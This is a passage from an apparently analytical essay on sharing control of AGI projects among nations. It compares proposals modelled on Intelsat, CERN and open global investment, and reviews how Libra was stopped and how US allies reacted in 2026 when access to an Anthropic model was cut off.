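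This is only modest evidence against international projects in general. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several other reasons, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The case is stronger evidence against a project whose host makes no early concession than against one whose members all give something up at the start.

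A country that joins an international project can lose its share if the host country changes its laws, as Britain did after the Second World War. Britain had contributed research and scientists to the American bomb project, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that their full collaboration would continue after the war. Congress ended most of it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain then built a bomb by itself and tested it in 1952.

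### Libra

Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency, on 18 June 2019. People would be able to send it to one another through Facebook's apps, which had more than two billion users. A reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt would back it. Facebook and 27 other organisations were to run it through a Geneva association in which no government had a seat.

Opposition to Libra began the day Facebook announced it. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and Maxine Waters, who chaired the US House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on it. Within a month the G7 finance ministers had expressed serious concerns. In October two American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that regulators would look harder at all their payment business if they took part. All three left within days. Facebook and its remaining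 partners scaled back the plan, renamed it Diem and sold its assets early in 2022 without launching a currency.

Libra had many owners and would have had a worldwide effect, but the governments that expected to lose some control over money had no say in it. They stopped it without seizing anything, because its partners needed the goodwill of regulators elsewhere. Its Swiss headquarters did not protect it from that pressure. Having an American company behind the plan did not help either, since American politicians were among the first to object.

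Global reach does not always provoke this reaction. ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, and most governments let it spread, although Italy's privacy regulator forced it offline there for about four weeks in 2023. Unlike a private world currency, a chatbot did not seem to threaten anything that governments regarded as theirs. But officials would have even more reason to object to an AI company than to Libra if they thought the company might soon be stronger than their armed forces.

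### Designs for sharing control

Recent proposals aim to share enough control to reassure other countries without requiring the United States to give up its lead. The most detailed, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would keep AGI in private companies and let people all over the world buy shares. Other researchers propose copying CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

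| Design | Who owns it | Who makes major decisions | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Probably the US government, after consulting its partners | Evidence that the project is peaceful |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Mainly nine founding states | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of the founders | Cheap access, trade and some equity, if they stop training frontier models |
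| Bostrom's open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | The company, within limits set by its home government | A chance to buy shares |
| A laboratory like CERN | Its member states | Its member states | Whatever the members agree to share |

Forethought proposes a project whose founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. It could not by itself decide what goals to train into the AI, whether to deploy it or whether to release the model. The United States or any four founders could block such a decision. Forethought thinks giving other countries influence over a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project with less bureaucracy.

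Several features would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. Half the data centres would be in other member countries. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

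Governments could use these switches to intervene in the project. If one government could use them alone, whichever founder was most alarmed could stop the work. In Bostrom's version, which is better, data centres keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. No country could then stop the work alone, but two-thirds of them together could. Either version requires that the host be unable to remove the device before anyone uses it, which would be hard to guarantee in a building that the host's soldiers could enter.

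Forethought's plan assumes that the US would not accept China as a founder. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that stopped training frontier models would share 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 1% of the total. That would do little to reduce China's fear of an American-led superintelligence, although China could join and buy more. The plan's promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty would matter more to China, if China could trust it.

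The threat of intervention is also one of the plan's reasons for the United States to share control. Other countries could withhold chip-making equipment, stop their citizens from working on American AI, or even threaten cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Forethought accepts that such threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

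Bostrom's proposal is partly an answer to his own 2014 prediction that a state could promptly nationalise a promising project. He hopes that politicians and wealthy people who own shares in an AGI company would resist nationalisation. In countries with weak legal systems, multinational companies similarly bring in prominent local families as partners. The company could also keep data centres and copies of its model abroad, and governments could promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise it. Foreign states, including rivals, could buy perhaps up to 20% each, which would give them an alternative to sabotage.

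In the example of the foreign company, these measures would prevent an attack if they cut the perceived chance of a takeover from 60% to 20%. But the host government could still forbid a product, vet the staff or halt development. Bostrom accepts that it might also restrict sales abroad, and that rivals would probably continue their own projects. His design would therefore protect investors' property more reliably than foreign users' access. In June 2026 the Singaporean and Qatari stakes in Anthropic did not prevent the order against foreigners. Dividends would also be poor compensation for a state that feared military defeat. And data centres abroad may be safer from the company's own government but more exposed to other countries' wars, as Amazon's were in the United Arab Emirates.

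A laboratory like CERN would give governments more direct control. CERN has had little trouble with sabotage, but it publishes its research and does no military work, so a rival gains almost nothing by stealing from or attacking it. An AGI laboratory would have to keep secrets while employing staff from many countries. Bostrom doubts that it could move as fast as a company, and points out that its existence would not stop anyone else from building AGI. Countries would also have to agree to close their own projects. He concedes that they might do this more willingly for a joint laboratory than for an American company.

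Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent because its technology had commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as an alternative model to CERN and the Manhattan Project. Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States holding about 61% of the votes, and other members gained more power over time. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries rather than attacking Intelsat.

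A satellite telephone network could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, however, and Moscow could safely take years to build its own version. A state that expected to lose a race to superintelligence might not have that much time. Belfield thinks it would have to accept the leader's dominance, reach an agreement or threaten the leader with escalating pressure.

### How allies reacted to losing access

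The recent order that took Fable 5 offline showed American allies that they could use a technology without having control over it. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's digital commissioner, protested that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, but he also saw the episode as a warning about AI's dangers.

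Four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the French civil service would adopt a tool from Mistral, the leading French AI company. He said France could not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off its access, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own advanced models or negotiate access to American ones. In comments that The Decoder collected, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with large joint investments in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts, link these to investment in data centres and back them with credible threats over trade. Contracts would be cheaper, but an American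 company cannot honour one if its government forbids it to, so Europe would have to rely mainly on the trade threats.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU obtained access only some time after the controls ended. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, complained that nobody had asked Europeans for their opinion when access returned, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. His company would gain from a European effort, but he was right that Europe had no part in the decision.

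European leaders have since been unsure how much independence they want. *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* reports that in September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. By 30 November she was warning that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". She pointed to seven planned "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies could train advanced models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

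Her special envoy for industrial AI proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. In June, Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, had put Europe's share of AI infrastructure below 5%. The Commission has also proposed a fund to invest in European technology companies and will review progress on the envoy's proposals in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*.

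The cost of European independence in AI is disputed. ITPro cites the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion and a study for the trade group CCIA Europe that put the cost at €115 billion over ten years. Most of the group's members are American companies, which have a reason to want Europe to keep buying from them.

None of these governments is known to have considered attacking or sabotaging Anthropic. They had lost a useful product and had no reason to expect an invasion, so the rule would not have predicted an attack. But the order gave them a reason to doubt American promises about any shared project and made a project without the United States more attractive.

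Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called for a coalition of "middle powers" earlier in the year. Britain, Canada and European countries would share computing resources with Japan and South Korea, and use their companies' place in the technology supply chain as leverage. Belfield thinks such a group could be a credible competitor, because it would include the Dutch and East Asian firms that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. However, its East Asian members depend on the United States for protection against China. Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection, and it could also stop Nvidia from selling chips to the group. The United States, the middle powers' closest ally, might therefore be the foreign state most able to intervene against their AGI project if they built one.
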